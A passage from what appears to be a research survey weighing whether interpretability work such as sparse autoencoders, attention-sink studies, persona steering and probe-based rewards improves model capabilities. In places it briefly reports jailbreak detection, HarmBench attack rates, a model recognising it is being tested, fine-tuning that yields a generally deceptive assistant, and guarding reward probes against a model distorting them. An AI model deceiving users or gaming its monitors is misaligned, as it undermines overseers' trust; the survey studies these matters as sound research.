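Attention sinks do not in themselves hurt performance. Sun and colleagues found that poorly chosen learning rates reduced them, while longer training made them stronger. In the Qwen follow-up, capping activations at 100 made training diverge, presumably because the cap removed the model's way of scaling its outputs without replacing it. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) separates two possible functions of a gate, letting a head abstain and filtering out noise. The added benefit of abstention shrank as the models grew, and the ordinary models were using the first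 token to abstain.

*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that the gate increases the memory needed during training, and that other methods reach a comparable loss. The gate's large advantage on long texts has been tested less. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the evidence stops at 128,000 tokens and 15 billion parameters, well short of what developers now deploy.

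The follow-up contains a clearer case of analysis leading to a design. Qiu and colleagues noticed that a few activations stay unusually large for nearly all tokens, even in Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss, and argued that models use them to rescale the rest during normalisation. If so, an explicit gate after normalisation should rescale them better. Adding one made the model easier to quantise and reduced the loss, though only slightly, from 1.957 to 1.951. Here an explanation of a trained network suggested a specific change to the next one, a step that seemed to be missing for circuits and features.

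### Whether this is interpretability

Potts counts research on attention sinks as interpretability. He concedes that much of it mixes informal analysis with intuition and trial and error, and looks unlike the structured methods most prominent in the field. But he argues that researchers who study a network's internals and use what they find to improve it are still doing interpretability, and that a definition that excludes the improvement is too narrow.

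There is a good case for counting the attention sink work as mechanistic interpretability. Xiao and colleagues inspected attention maps, formed a hypothesis about the softmax, and tested it by replacing and removing tokens. That fits the usual description of the field better than many studies that use its name. It would also be odd for the classification to depend on whether Anthropic or an efficiency laboratory published the experiment.

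The argument for a narrower definition is that the broad one includes too much. Engineers inspect activations whenever a training run fails. If all of that is interpretability, then interpretability does improve models, but this doesn't show that the programme of finding features and circuits improves them, and that programme is the work people worry about publishing. It contributed little to the remedies described here. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) now gives a circuit-level account, and reports that removing the query biases, a set of learned constants, is enough to shrink the sink drastically in that model. But it appeared after released models already had gates and learned sink terms.

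The broader definition seems right for asking whether knowledge of a network's internals can help developers. Knowledge of sinks has helped them modestly. StreamingLLM greatly reduced the compute needed to run long conversations, and gpt-oss has a component based on the same insight. The Qwen gate brought a gain of perhaps 1.1 to 1.2 in dense models, though its developers could have had most of that gain without knowing about sinks.

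For counting spillover, however, the purpose of the research matters more than its label, and these researchers aimed for efficiency and performance from the start. Xiao found the sinks during an internship at Meta, where he was working on making models handle longer conversations. So even on Potts's definition, almost none of the gain counts toward the total for safety research. A small part might if earlier safety-motivated work had made the discovery possible, but the known precursors don't suggest this. MIT HAN Lab mentions a 2019 study of the language model BERT that had already interpreted heavy attention to punctuation and separator tokens as a way for heads to do nothing. Researchers working on image models at Meta found a similar pattern in the same summer as Xiao.

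## Sparse autoencoders: many features, few uses in building models

Sparse autoencoders are meant to list as many as possible of the concepts that a layer represents, a much broader aim than that of research on attention sinks, which started from one odd pattern. Interpretability researchers have put a great deal of work into them, largely for safety, so any gain in capabilities would clearly count as spillover. So far, they are the best example of work that finds features without identifying a training setting to change.

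### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a finished language model, and the language model itself does not change. The encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and a matching column of W_dec holds the feature's direction. The function σ sets weak entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise an objective with two parts. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, which describes Google DeepMind's collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 language models, used this one:

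objective = |x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active features)

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a charge of λ for every active feature. Suppose that a layer has only two activations, with the values 3.1 and 3.9, and that the autoencoder can describe them in two ways:

- One feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 5 gives 3 and 4, with a squared error of 0.02.
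- Two features, one for each activation, reproduce both values exactly.

If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.12 with the single feature and 0.20 with the pair, so training favours the single feature. If λ is 0.01, the losses are 0.03 and 0.02, so training favours the pair. The features therefore depend partly on λ, which researchers choose.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes an autoencoder that doesn't need λ. It keeps the k strongest features, sets the rest to zero and minimises only the reconstruction error. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features died, meaning that they stopped activating during training and wasted compute. Countermeasures reduced this to 7% in the largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features.

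The labels come afterwards, and in most cases another language model writes them.

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the language model's activations, including those that led to wrong predictions. Its objective doesn't use the correct next token. A perfect autoencoder would reproduce the model exactly, including its mistakes, so the best possible result is the loss the model already had.

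A developer can't tell from a feature label such as "bridges" which training setting to change, or even whether the model knows too little about bridges.

Methods have moved more easily in the other direction, from scaling-law research to interpretability. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI planned their autoencoders by fitting power laws to the reconstruction error and finding the best learning rates on small autoencoders, then extending the trend to large ones.

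### Compute, storage and lost accuracy

Gemma Scope contains more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. Lieberum and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Training the collection took over 6 × 10²² operations, more than 20% of the compute used for GPT-3. Porian and colleagues fitted a scaling law with at most 3 × 10²⁰ operations, so the compute used for Gemma Scope would be enough for at least 200 such fits.

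Storing the activations for 8 billion tokens from a single place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model takes about 100 tebibytes. The team saved about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes) of activations for the whole collection, which was still at least ten times cheaper than computing them again.

Researchers also have to repeat the work for each new model, because its activations are different. For Gemma 3, Google researchers trained a new collection. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the work used about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times the earlier figure, and that the autoencoders and related tools have over a trillion parameters in total. The largest language model they were built for has 27 billion parameters.

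But the features still miss much of what the model uses. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested their largest autoencoder by replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 0.1.

The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the layer's activations to zero. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure because zeroing a layer almost destroys a model, so the score makes the autoencoder look better than it is.

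The 10% figure reflects what the features leave out. Users of GPT-4 need not be affected, since a researcher can study the features while the model runs on its original activations. Researchers can also steer a model without the full loss. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) calculate the reconstruction error, change the strength of one feature and then add the error back, which preserves what the autoencoder missed.

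### Steering compared with a plain prompt

A finding can be useful without lowering the loss, for example if it helps developers control what a model does. A feature with a clear label seems convenient for this purpose. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested this by comparing features with the methods that developers already use.

Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the published labels for Gemma Scope and ran two tests on the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while including the concept in its answer. Another language model gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for the concept, the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores zero. They chose the best of 14 steering strengths using half of the instructions,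 then scored the method on the other half.

The second test, detection, was to tell whether a passage contains the concept. Its measure, AUROC, is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random passage with the concept than to a random passage without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
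| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns an edit to the activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction learned for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
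| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

The difference in means, about the simplest way to find a direction, is the average activation on passages with the concept minus the average on passages without it. It did better than the autoencoder on both tests and needs only a small set of examples. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, at less than $0.00006 each, so the data for one concept cost under a cent.

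Poor labels explain much of the detection result. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the feature that best separated their examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words works about as well. The chosen features also steered the model no better than before, so a feature that recognises a concept well may still be bad at producing it.

Prompting also scored higher on the larger model, at 1.07 compared with about 0.7 on the smaller one, while the autoencoders' score hardly changed. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison shows why it is hard for features to match prompting here. Developers train models to follow instructions, and every improvement in that makes prompting more effective.

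Bias against interpretability probably doesn't explain the result. Potts, a co-author, argues elsewhere that interpretability has led to better models, and the paper presents ReFT-r1, its own method for finding directions, as a sign that steering can improve.

The best defense of autoencoders came in May 2026, when Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for features whose activity predicted a tag such as "baseball", dropped those with little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features came close to LoRA's score on AxBench but was still not fully competitive with prompting.

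This is a real improvement, and it confirms that the first test underestimated the features. But the procedure also makes the task easier by choosing concepts for which a good feature exists, whereas a developer usually starts with the concept and needs a method that works for it. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting is an unfair baseline, since developers trained the model to follow instructions. That is a reasonable point about the quality of features, but a developer who only wants the behaviour will still use a prompt.

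### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test in which they had expected sparse autoencoders to do well. The task was to detect harmful user requests from a model's activations, and the difficulty was doing so for kinds of prompts the detector had not been trained on.

They trained on 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks, texts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for example by asking how many words a dangerous-looking text contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and disguises.

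An ordinary linear probe reads all the activations and can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. Smith and colleagues expected a probe that reads only a few autoencoder features to avoid this, because it would have to rely on the main concepts. The results went the other way:

- The ordinary probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new kinds of prompts.
- A probe on a single feature did much worse and could not even fit the training data.
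- A probe on about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse on the new kinds.

Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the ordinary probe. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations. These probes did worse than probes on the original activations, especially on the new prompts, so the autoencoder had lost some information about harmful intent before anyone selected a feature.

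The features did help the team find flaws in the data. While looking for the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the team found one that seemed to respond to question marks. All the questions in the training set were harmless, so a detector could have scored well by classifying questions as harmless. The team corrected this and similar flaws before training any of the final probes, so the ordinary probe also benefited from the autoencoder.

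Of these tests, this one comes closest to a training setting, because data is itself a training setting and developers of language models have to find flaws in far larger collections of text. But the evidence for a gain is weak. The data set had only a few thousand examples, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods without autoencoders can find similar flaws. The paper also compares probes across many data sets and under difficult conditions, such as scarce or badly labelled data. Autoencoders did better on some data sets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement.

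Sparse autoencoders have beaten proper baselines in a few cases. In one study, their features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Smith and colleagues consider most such cases somewhat niche or contrived.

Autoencoders that score better on the usual measure, reconstruction error, may not solve the problem. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that this measure may be a poor guide to practical usefulness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented in 2026, supports this with artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four designs it tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

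### Google DeepMind's change of direction

After these results, Smith and colleagues stopped prioritising basic research on autoencoders. They argued that if autoencoders were a major advance, it should have been easier to find tasks on which they beat simple methods. They still expected the method to help with exploring puzzling behaviour, and their team released Gemma Scope 2 that December for other researchers to use. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that basic work on such tools is no longer a priority.

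The same month, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider change, in which the team gave up ambitious reverse engineering as its main goal. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models as stand-ins for those problems. The methods need not be mechanistic.

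In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the team, used an example from Anthropic. Researchers there had studied whether a Claude model recognised that it was being tested, and simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. Nanda had earlier worked out the modular-addition circuit, one of the best-known successes of full reverse engineering. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised his view that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

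Others have not given up the ambitious goal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, lists that goal and the pragmatic approach among six current orientations. It too says it is unclear whether present methods are adequate for the safety problems that behavioural testing leaves unsolved.

The change could increase spillover. A team that tests whether its method beats a prompt or a linear probe is using much the same standard as a product developer. If a method passes, other people will probably want it for purposes unrelated to safety. A catalogue of features that beats no baseline carries little such risk. The increase is only an expectation so far, because the clearest winners in these comparisons were prompts and probes, which developers already had.

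### Training a model to be readable

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to interpret models that were not designed to be interpretable. The alternative is to make interpretability a goal of training, which necessarily changes the training settings.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. After each update, the training program kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand survived. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model is less able to spread a concept over many of them.

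The team trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the task loss at 0.15. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another identifies its type. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies the type to the end of the string. Understanding a circuit like this took a researcher about a day.

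Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. A long list dilutes the average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit revealed a weakness that a developer might well want to fix, but the team used the weakness to check their explanation. Fixing it would still have required choosing a change in the data or the architecture and testing it.

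Sparse training takes far more compute than ordinary training to reach the same performance. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion entries in its matrices. The training program calculates a gradient for every entry, because there is no way to tell in advance which ones will stay nonzero. Gao and colleagues call the models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the strongest ordinary models. They suggest using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, through a trained translation between the two models' activations, but have only preliminary results.

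The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This is among the year's best interpretability results, but it doesn't make sparse models any cheaper to train.

*Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (Guide Labs, 2026) is much more optimistic, reporting that the company's models become predictably more interpretable with scale. Guide Labs sells the idea of interpretable models, and it is reporting on its own training method.

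Guide Labs first labels the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the model makes its prediction, an added module splits the activations into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the part that the labelled concepts explain, u is the part explained by further concepts that the model learns on its own, and ε is the rest. The model's last step is linear, so each part's contribution to the score of every possible next token can be calculated exactly. The company trains the module together with the model.

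It then measured how well the module detects concepts, how separate k and u are, how much of each prediction passes through the concepts, and how well the learned concepts match their labels. For each measure m, it fitted a formula of the same kind as DeepMind's for loss:

m(P, D) = e ± (A/P^α + B/D^β)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Larger models were mainly better at detecting concepts and keeping the two groups apart, while more data mainly improved the match with human labels. The formula accounted for 62% to 94% of the variation between models, compared with 49% to 75% for a formula based on compute alone. As a check, the company compared predictions from smaller models with the results of its 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B. Three measures were close to the predictions and one was better than predicted.

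This interpretability research does give advice about training settings. A developer could use the formula to decide how to split compute between size and data. But the advice is for making a model more readable, and the best split for that may not give the lowest loss.

Another, simpler reason for the improvement is that the training method directly rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts and for keeping k and u from overlapping. Models usually get better with scale at what their training rewards, so progress on at least these two measures is not very surprising, and it doesn't show that ordinary models become easier to understand as they grow. The company's announcement also doesn't compare the loss with that of an ordinary model trained on the same budget, which is needed to judge how much the method reduces performance.

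### Whether the cost is shrinking

An autoencoder's reconstruction error falls as the number of features grows, but apparently only to a limit. Gao and colleagues' 2024 work on GPT-4 includes a formula for the error of a fully trained autoencoder, scaled so that 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. With 128 active features, the formula gives an error of 0.34 for an autoencoder with 131,000 features and 0.23 for one with 16.8 million. According to the formula, the error would not fall below 0.18 however many features were added.

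Allowing more features to be active at once lowers the error floor but makes the description less sparse. The other difficulty is model size. In the same experiments, a larger language model needed a larger autoencoder to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the autoencoder grew. A fixed number of features therefore describes each new generation of models less well.

The results for weight-sparse models are more encouraging in one way. When the OpenAI team enlarged the matrices but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both loss and interpretability improved, so some of the apparent trade-off between them is a matter of scale. But most of the added entries are zeros that the training program still has to process, so the improvement requires more compute. The team also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.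 On this evidence, the performance penalty is not fixed, but nobody has shown that it becomes small in a model of useful size.

Even if it did, the compute-equivalent gain would be 1, meaning the interpretable model would be as good as an ordinary one trained with the same compute. That would matter a great deal for safety, because developers would have less reason to avoid interpretable models. To get a gain above 1, someone would have to use the features to change the data, rewards or updates in a way that improves the model.

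## Using interpretability during training

Since 2025, several groups have used features and probes to change a model's training data, rewards or updates. Their work is the strongest evidence that interpretability may be starting to give developers settings they can adjust during training, as the maturity view predicts. So far it has mostly improved particular behaviours or lowered the cost of supervising them, with much less evidence that it increases general capability.

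### Goodfire's proposal

The most ambitious plan for using interpretability during training is *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in February 2026. It describes current training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the reward, and train again. Scaling analysis can predict the loss of a run, but not which habits the model will pick up from its examples. Goodfire wants to replace this with what it calls intentional design, which would use the model's internal features to see what each example would teach it, and then let a developer, or another language model that follows written principles, choose which of those things the model learns.

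Its illustration is a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire takes the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each activation, and gives every sparse autoencoder feature a score:

score of feature j = average over all tokens of a_j × (d_j · g)

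Here a_j is the feature's strength at a token, d_j is its direction, and g is the gradient at that token, signed so that a positive score means training would strengthen the feature.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arithmetic feature has the direction (1, 0), the pirate feature has the direction (0, 1), and training would push the activations by (0.3, 0.5). If the features have strengths of 4 and 2, their scores are 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Training on the text would then strengthen pirate speech almost as much as arithmetic. In Goodfire's analysis, training would also have strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with arithmetic or pirate speech.

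Goodfire warns that deleting the pirate part of the push, leaving (0.3, 0), eventually fails. The text still contains pirate words, so the model can lower its loss on them only by making them more likely, and a large network has many ways to do that. Suppose the score of the word "matey" is x₂ + 0.1x₃, where x₂ is the activation the developer has blocked and x₃ is another one. Raising x₃ by 10 has the same effect as raising x₂ by 1. Training takes longer, but the model still learns to talk like a pirate without using the direction the developer is watching.

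Deletion is more likely to work when the data gives the model another way to lower its loss. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* notes that gradient descent generally finds the easiest solution. A model trained on insecure code, for example, can learn the narrow habit of writing such code or become a generally deceptive assistant. If a developer blocks the broad lesson, the model can still learn the narrow one, so the block only has to be harder to get around than the narrow lesson is to learn. Nanda reports that this "seems to somewhat work" in concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted directions from the activations during training.

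Goodfire calls its general principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients. The aim is to set up training so that it does not push the model to learn the unwanted lesson. The company says suitable algorithms exist, but its essay gives no results for the pirate example. The company also concedes that a developer could solve this case by other means, such as generating arithmetic texts without the pirate speech. It claims its own approach would have the advantage of working on each example as it comes, without extra data.

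Goodfire's earlier essay, *On Optimism for Interpretability*, predicted that the field would find ways to improve alignment predictably by adding compute, much as scaling laws describe for loss. The 2026 essay goes further, predicting that models will learn from fewer examples and improve far more for the same compute. That would be a gain in capabilities even if the purpose is alignment. Goodfire has not yet published a measurement that supports this prediction.

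### Changed behaviour: preventative steering

Preventative steering is an older and simpler method that follows the same principle. It comes from a 2025 paper on persona vectors by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and their colleagues. A persona vector is a direction in the activations for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate (state invented facts). Ordinary steering would subtract the trait's vector while the model generates text, whereas preventative steering adds it during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

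Adding an unwanted trait to a model's activations during training removes the pressure to learn it. Suppose a model's activations normally have a strength of 2 in the hallucination direction, and the training texts are easiest to reproduce at a strength of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce a strength of 5. If the developer adds 3 to the activations during training, the strength is already 5 and the weights don't need to change to raise it. When the developer removes the 3 after training, the strength returns to 2.

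*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025), by two of the paper's researchers, tested this on a model that had to learn new facts. A true fact that is new to a model closely resembles an invented one, because the model would not have produced either before, so fine-tuning on new facts may teach it to make claims it has low confidence in. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1,000 facts from after the model's training data ends, each rephrased as 20 short conversations.

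Before fine-tuning, the model answered about 6% of the questions about these facts correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its original level, at different costs:

- Subtracting the vector during generation cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered MMLU scores.
- Adding the vector during fine-tuning left accuracy at 79% and MMLU scores intact.

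Preventative steering was clearly the better of the two, but it still scored 14 percentage points lower on the new facts than fine-tuning alone. The developer gets a better-behaved model that has learned somewhat less, so the method changes behaviour without improving general capability.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, an outside team, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), tested the method on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They confirmed that it does little harm to MMLU scores, which varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs. The traits were harder to suppress. After fine-tuning without steering on data meant to produce a trait, the models scored 89% to 100% for it. With preventative steering at its strongest setting, they still scored 70% to 95% for hallucination and 28% to 76% for sycophancy. Part of the difference may be that Tang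 and colleagues added the vector at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi added it at every layer.

The audit also found changes that a developer checking only MMLU would have missed. Steering against hallucination made the models refuse far more harmful requests. On the largest model, attacks from HarmBench, a standard collection of such requests, succeeded 91% of the time without steering and 6% with it. Tang and colleagues suspect that the hallucination data had damaged the model's refusals and that steering partly undid the damage. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On the same model, one measure of compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% while another fell from 67% to 61%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

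In *Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) used sparse autoencoder features for similar repairs. They looked at cases where a model given an English prompt unexpectedly switched to Chinese. In one faulty answer, a feature for Chinese was highly active, and suppressing it removed the Chinese text. To reduce such switching permanently, the team added a fine-tuning loss term that penalises language-specific features.

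The team treated endless repetition differently. Models seldom repeat themselves endlessly during reinforcement learning, so training has few chances to penalise it. The team therefore strengthened the features for repetition to produce more bad examples for training to penalise. This changes the examples the model learns from, and the developer can judge those examples by reading them.

### Cheaper supervision: a reward from a probe

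Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer that the model tries. A program can check a calculation or run a piece of code, but checking a long factual answer means looking up each claim. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of this work with probes. The team, all of them at Goodfire, trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims and to correct the ones it makes:

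1. Gemma wrote long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims and checked them with web searches.
2. The team trained one probe to find claims from Gemma's activations and another to predict which ones Gemini would reject.
3. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a suitable response.
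4. Two further probes, trained on Gemini's grades, scored the retractions and the corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's output. Reinforcement learning changed only the new model's weights, so the new model could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by altering its own activations in ways that distort the probes' readings.

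The headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Most of this reduction doesn't come from the trained weights alone. It requires the probes to keep watching the model after training and, for each flagged claim, to choose the best of 32 proposed responses. Prasad and colleagues divide the 58% as follows:

- The trained model makes 10% fewer false claims even without any help from the probes.
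- Inserting the corrections into the answer accounts for another 35%, because the model makes fewer mistakes in the text that follows.
- The corrections themselves resolve enough of the remaining false claims to account for 13%.

The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted, already achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. Training also helped, and the rate of successful corrections was still rising when the team stopped after 360 steps. But a developer who uses only the trained weights, without monitoring or inserted corrections, gets the 10% reduction.

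The saving in supervision is much larger. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818 over the first 300 steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or about 90 times as much. The comparison covers only computing the rewards, not producing the Gemini labels the team needed to train the probes. It also doesn't show whether a model trained directly on Gemini's grades would have been better.

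Asking Gemma to grade its own corrections would also avoid the use of Gemini. The team compared this with the probes by using each method to select the best of 256 responses from the untrained model. The probes' selections were correct nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about its mistakes that its grades don't reflect, so access to the internals here provides something a prompt can't. In the steering and detection tests on sparse autoencoders, features had mostly failed to beat such simple alternatives.

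General benchmark scores hardly changed. MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, GSM8K rose from 72.3% to 73.0%, and most others changed by less than a point. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini picked the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time.

The company reported these figures for its own method, and no outside group has replicated them yet. Gemini also graded the final results, using much the same procedure that produced the training labels. The model may therefore have learned from the probes to produce outputs that Gemini wrongly approves. The team checked many of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk.

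Whether fewer hallucinations count as greater capability depends partly on the definition of capability. Users would call the model better, but nothing suggests that it can solve harder problems. Using a probe as a reward is also close to existing practice. A commenter on Nanda's post remarked that an ordinary reward model is basically a probe on a language model's last layer. Developers have trained models with reward models for years, so they might well have arrived at probes on other layers without interpretability research.

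### Training data chosen by feature

Features can also reduce the number of examples that a developer needs. The Qwen team used them to find gaps in safety training data, from which a model learns which requests to refuse. They listed the features that seemed relevant to safety, then looked for those that no example in the data activated. A language model wrote new requests and answers from the descriptions of the missing features, and the team kept only the examples that activated the intended feature.

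In the most useful comparison, the Qwen team held the amount of safety data fixed and replaced randomly generated examples with feature-based ones. The feature-based examples covered 99.74% of the target features, while the random ones left substantial gaps. The team reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 4,000 real and 4,000 feature-based examples produced safety scores approaching those from 120,000 safety examples, and that general ability held up and in some cases improved. The method reduces the data needed to supervise one kind of behaviour, but this too is a developer's claim about its own models.

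The results are less encouraging when the aim is to teach a model to follow instructions in general. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, picked 100 examples from each of two large data sets and fine-tuned a different model on each selection. They ranked the autoencoder's features by

importance = average activation × size of the feature's direction ÷ entropy of its non-zero activations

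so that strong, common and steady features came first. They then chose the examples that expressed the top features most strongly, along with one feature picked at random for variety. The features came from Gemma 3, while the models they fine-tuned were Llama and Qwen models, so this use of features does not require a new autoencoder for each model.

They compared the selection with 100 random examples and with two methods that don't use features. GRAPE favors examples to which the model already assigns high probability, and S2L tracks how a small model's loss on each example changes during training. In the table, AlpacaEval is the percentage of answers that a judge model rated above a reference answer, and Leaderboard is an average over standard benchmarks.

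| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B: AlpacaEval | Llama 3.1 8B: Leaderboard | Qwen 3 8B: AlpacaEval | Qwen 3 8B: Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 0.31 | 26.85 | 12.16 | 42.58 |
| 100 random | 0.00 | 24.13 | 12.00 | 40.80 |
| 100 by GRAPE | 0.28 | 23.85 | 15.60 | 41.10 |
| 100 by S2L | 0.55 | 23.99 | 14.77 | 41.07 |
| 100 by features | 0.95 | 23.70 | 13.66 | 41.17 |

On Qwen, feature-based selection beat random selection but did worse than both alternatives on AlpacaEval. It came first on Llama, but the test had only 300 prompts, so a score of 0.95% is about three wins. The full data sets gave the best Leaderboard scores for both models, and on Llama even random examples gave a better Leaderboard score than feature-based ones. The ranking also produced the same top four features for both data sets, which suggests that it picks up what instruction data has in common more than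 what distinguishes one data set from another. These results give no reason to prefer feature-based selection to methods that don't need an autoencoder.

### General capability: predicting concepts as well as tokens

*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, makes the strongest claim of a general gain. It uses autoencoder features as an additional target during pretraining. Its method, CoCoMix, runs the training text through GPT-2, a small older model, and passes GPT-2's activations through an autoencoder trained on them. It then selects the features that most influence GPT-2's next-token prediction. The new model has to predict these features as well as the next token. CoCoMix compresses the predicted features into a single vector and inserts it after the token for the rest of the network to use.

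A model with 1.38 billion parameters trained in this way matched ordinary pretraining with 21.5% fewer tokens. In a shorter comparison on 20 billion tokens, it had a perplexity of 13.9, against 14.3 for ordinary pretraining, and averaged 49.7% accuracy on five tests of common sense, against 48.7%. Training the model to copy GPT-2's predictions directly, a standard technique called distillation, gave 14.2 and 49.1%, so the features were more useful to the larger model than GPT-2's own predictions.

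CoCoMix needs 21.5% fewer tokens to match ordinary pretraining, which would be a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.27 if each token took the same compute. But the inserted vectors double the number of positions that the later layers process. If the insertion comes halfway through the network, compute per token rises by about half, and the model needs about 18% more compute in total to match ordinary pretraining. Running GPT-2 over the text adds to this. Tack and colleagues acknowledge that CoCoMix uses more operations than ordinary pretraining. On these figures, it looks more useful to a developer short of text than to one short of compute.

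Two smaller experiments, on models with 69 million parameters, suggest that the features do help. In one, CoCoMix did better than a model given blank "pause" tokens in place of the feature vectors, which provided a comparable amount of extra computation. In the other, performance got worse when the model predicted GPT-2's whole activations instead of selected features, so splitting the activations into features seems to have mattered.

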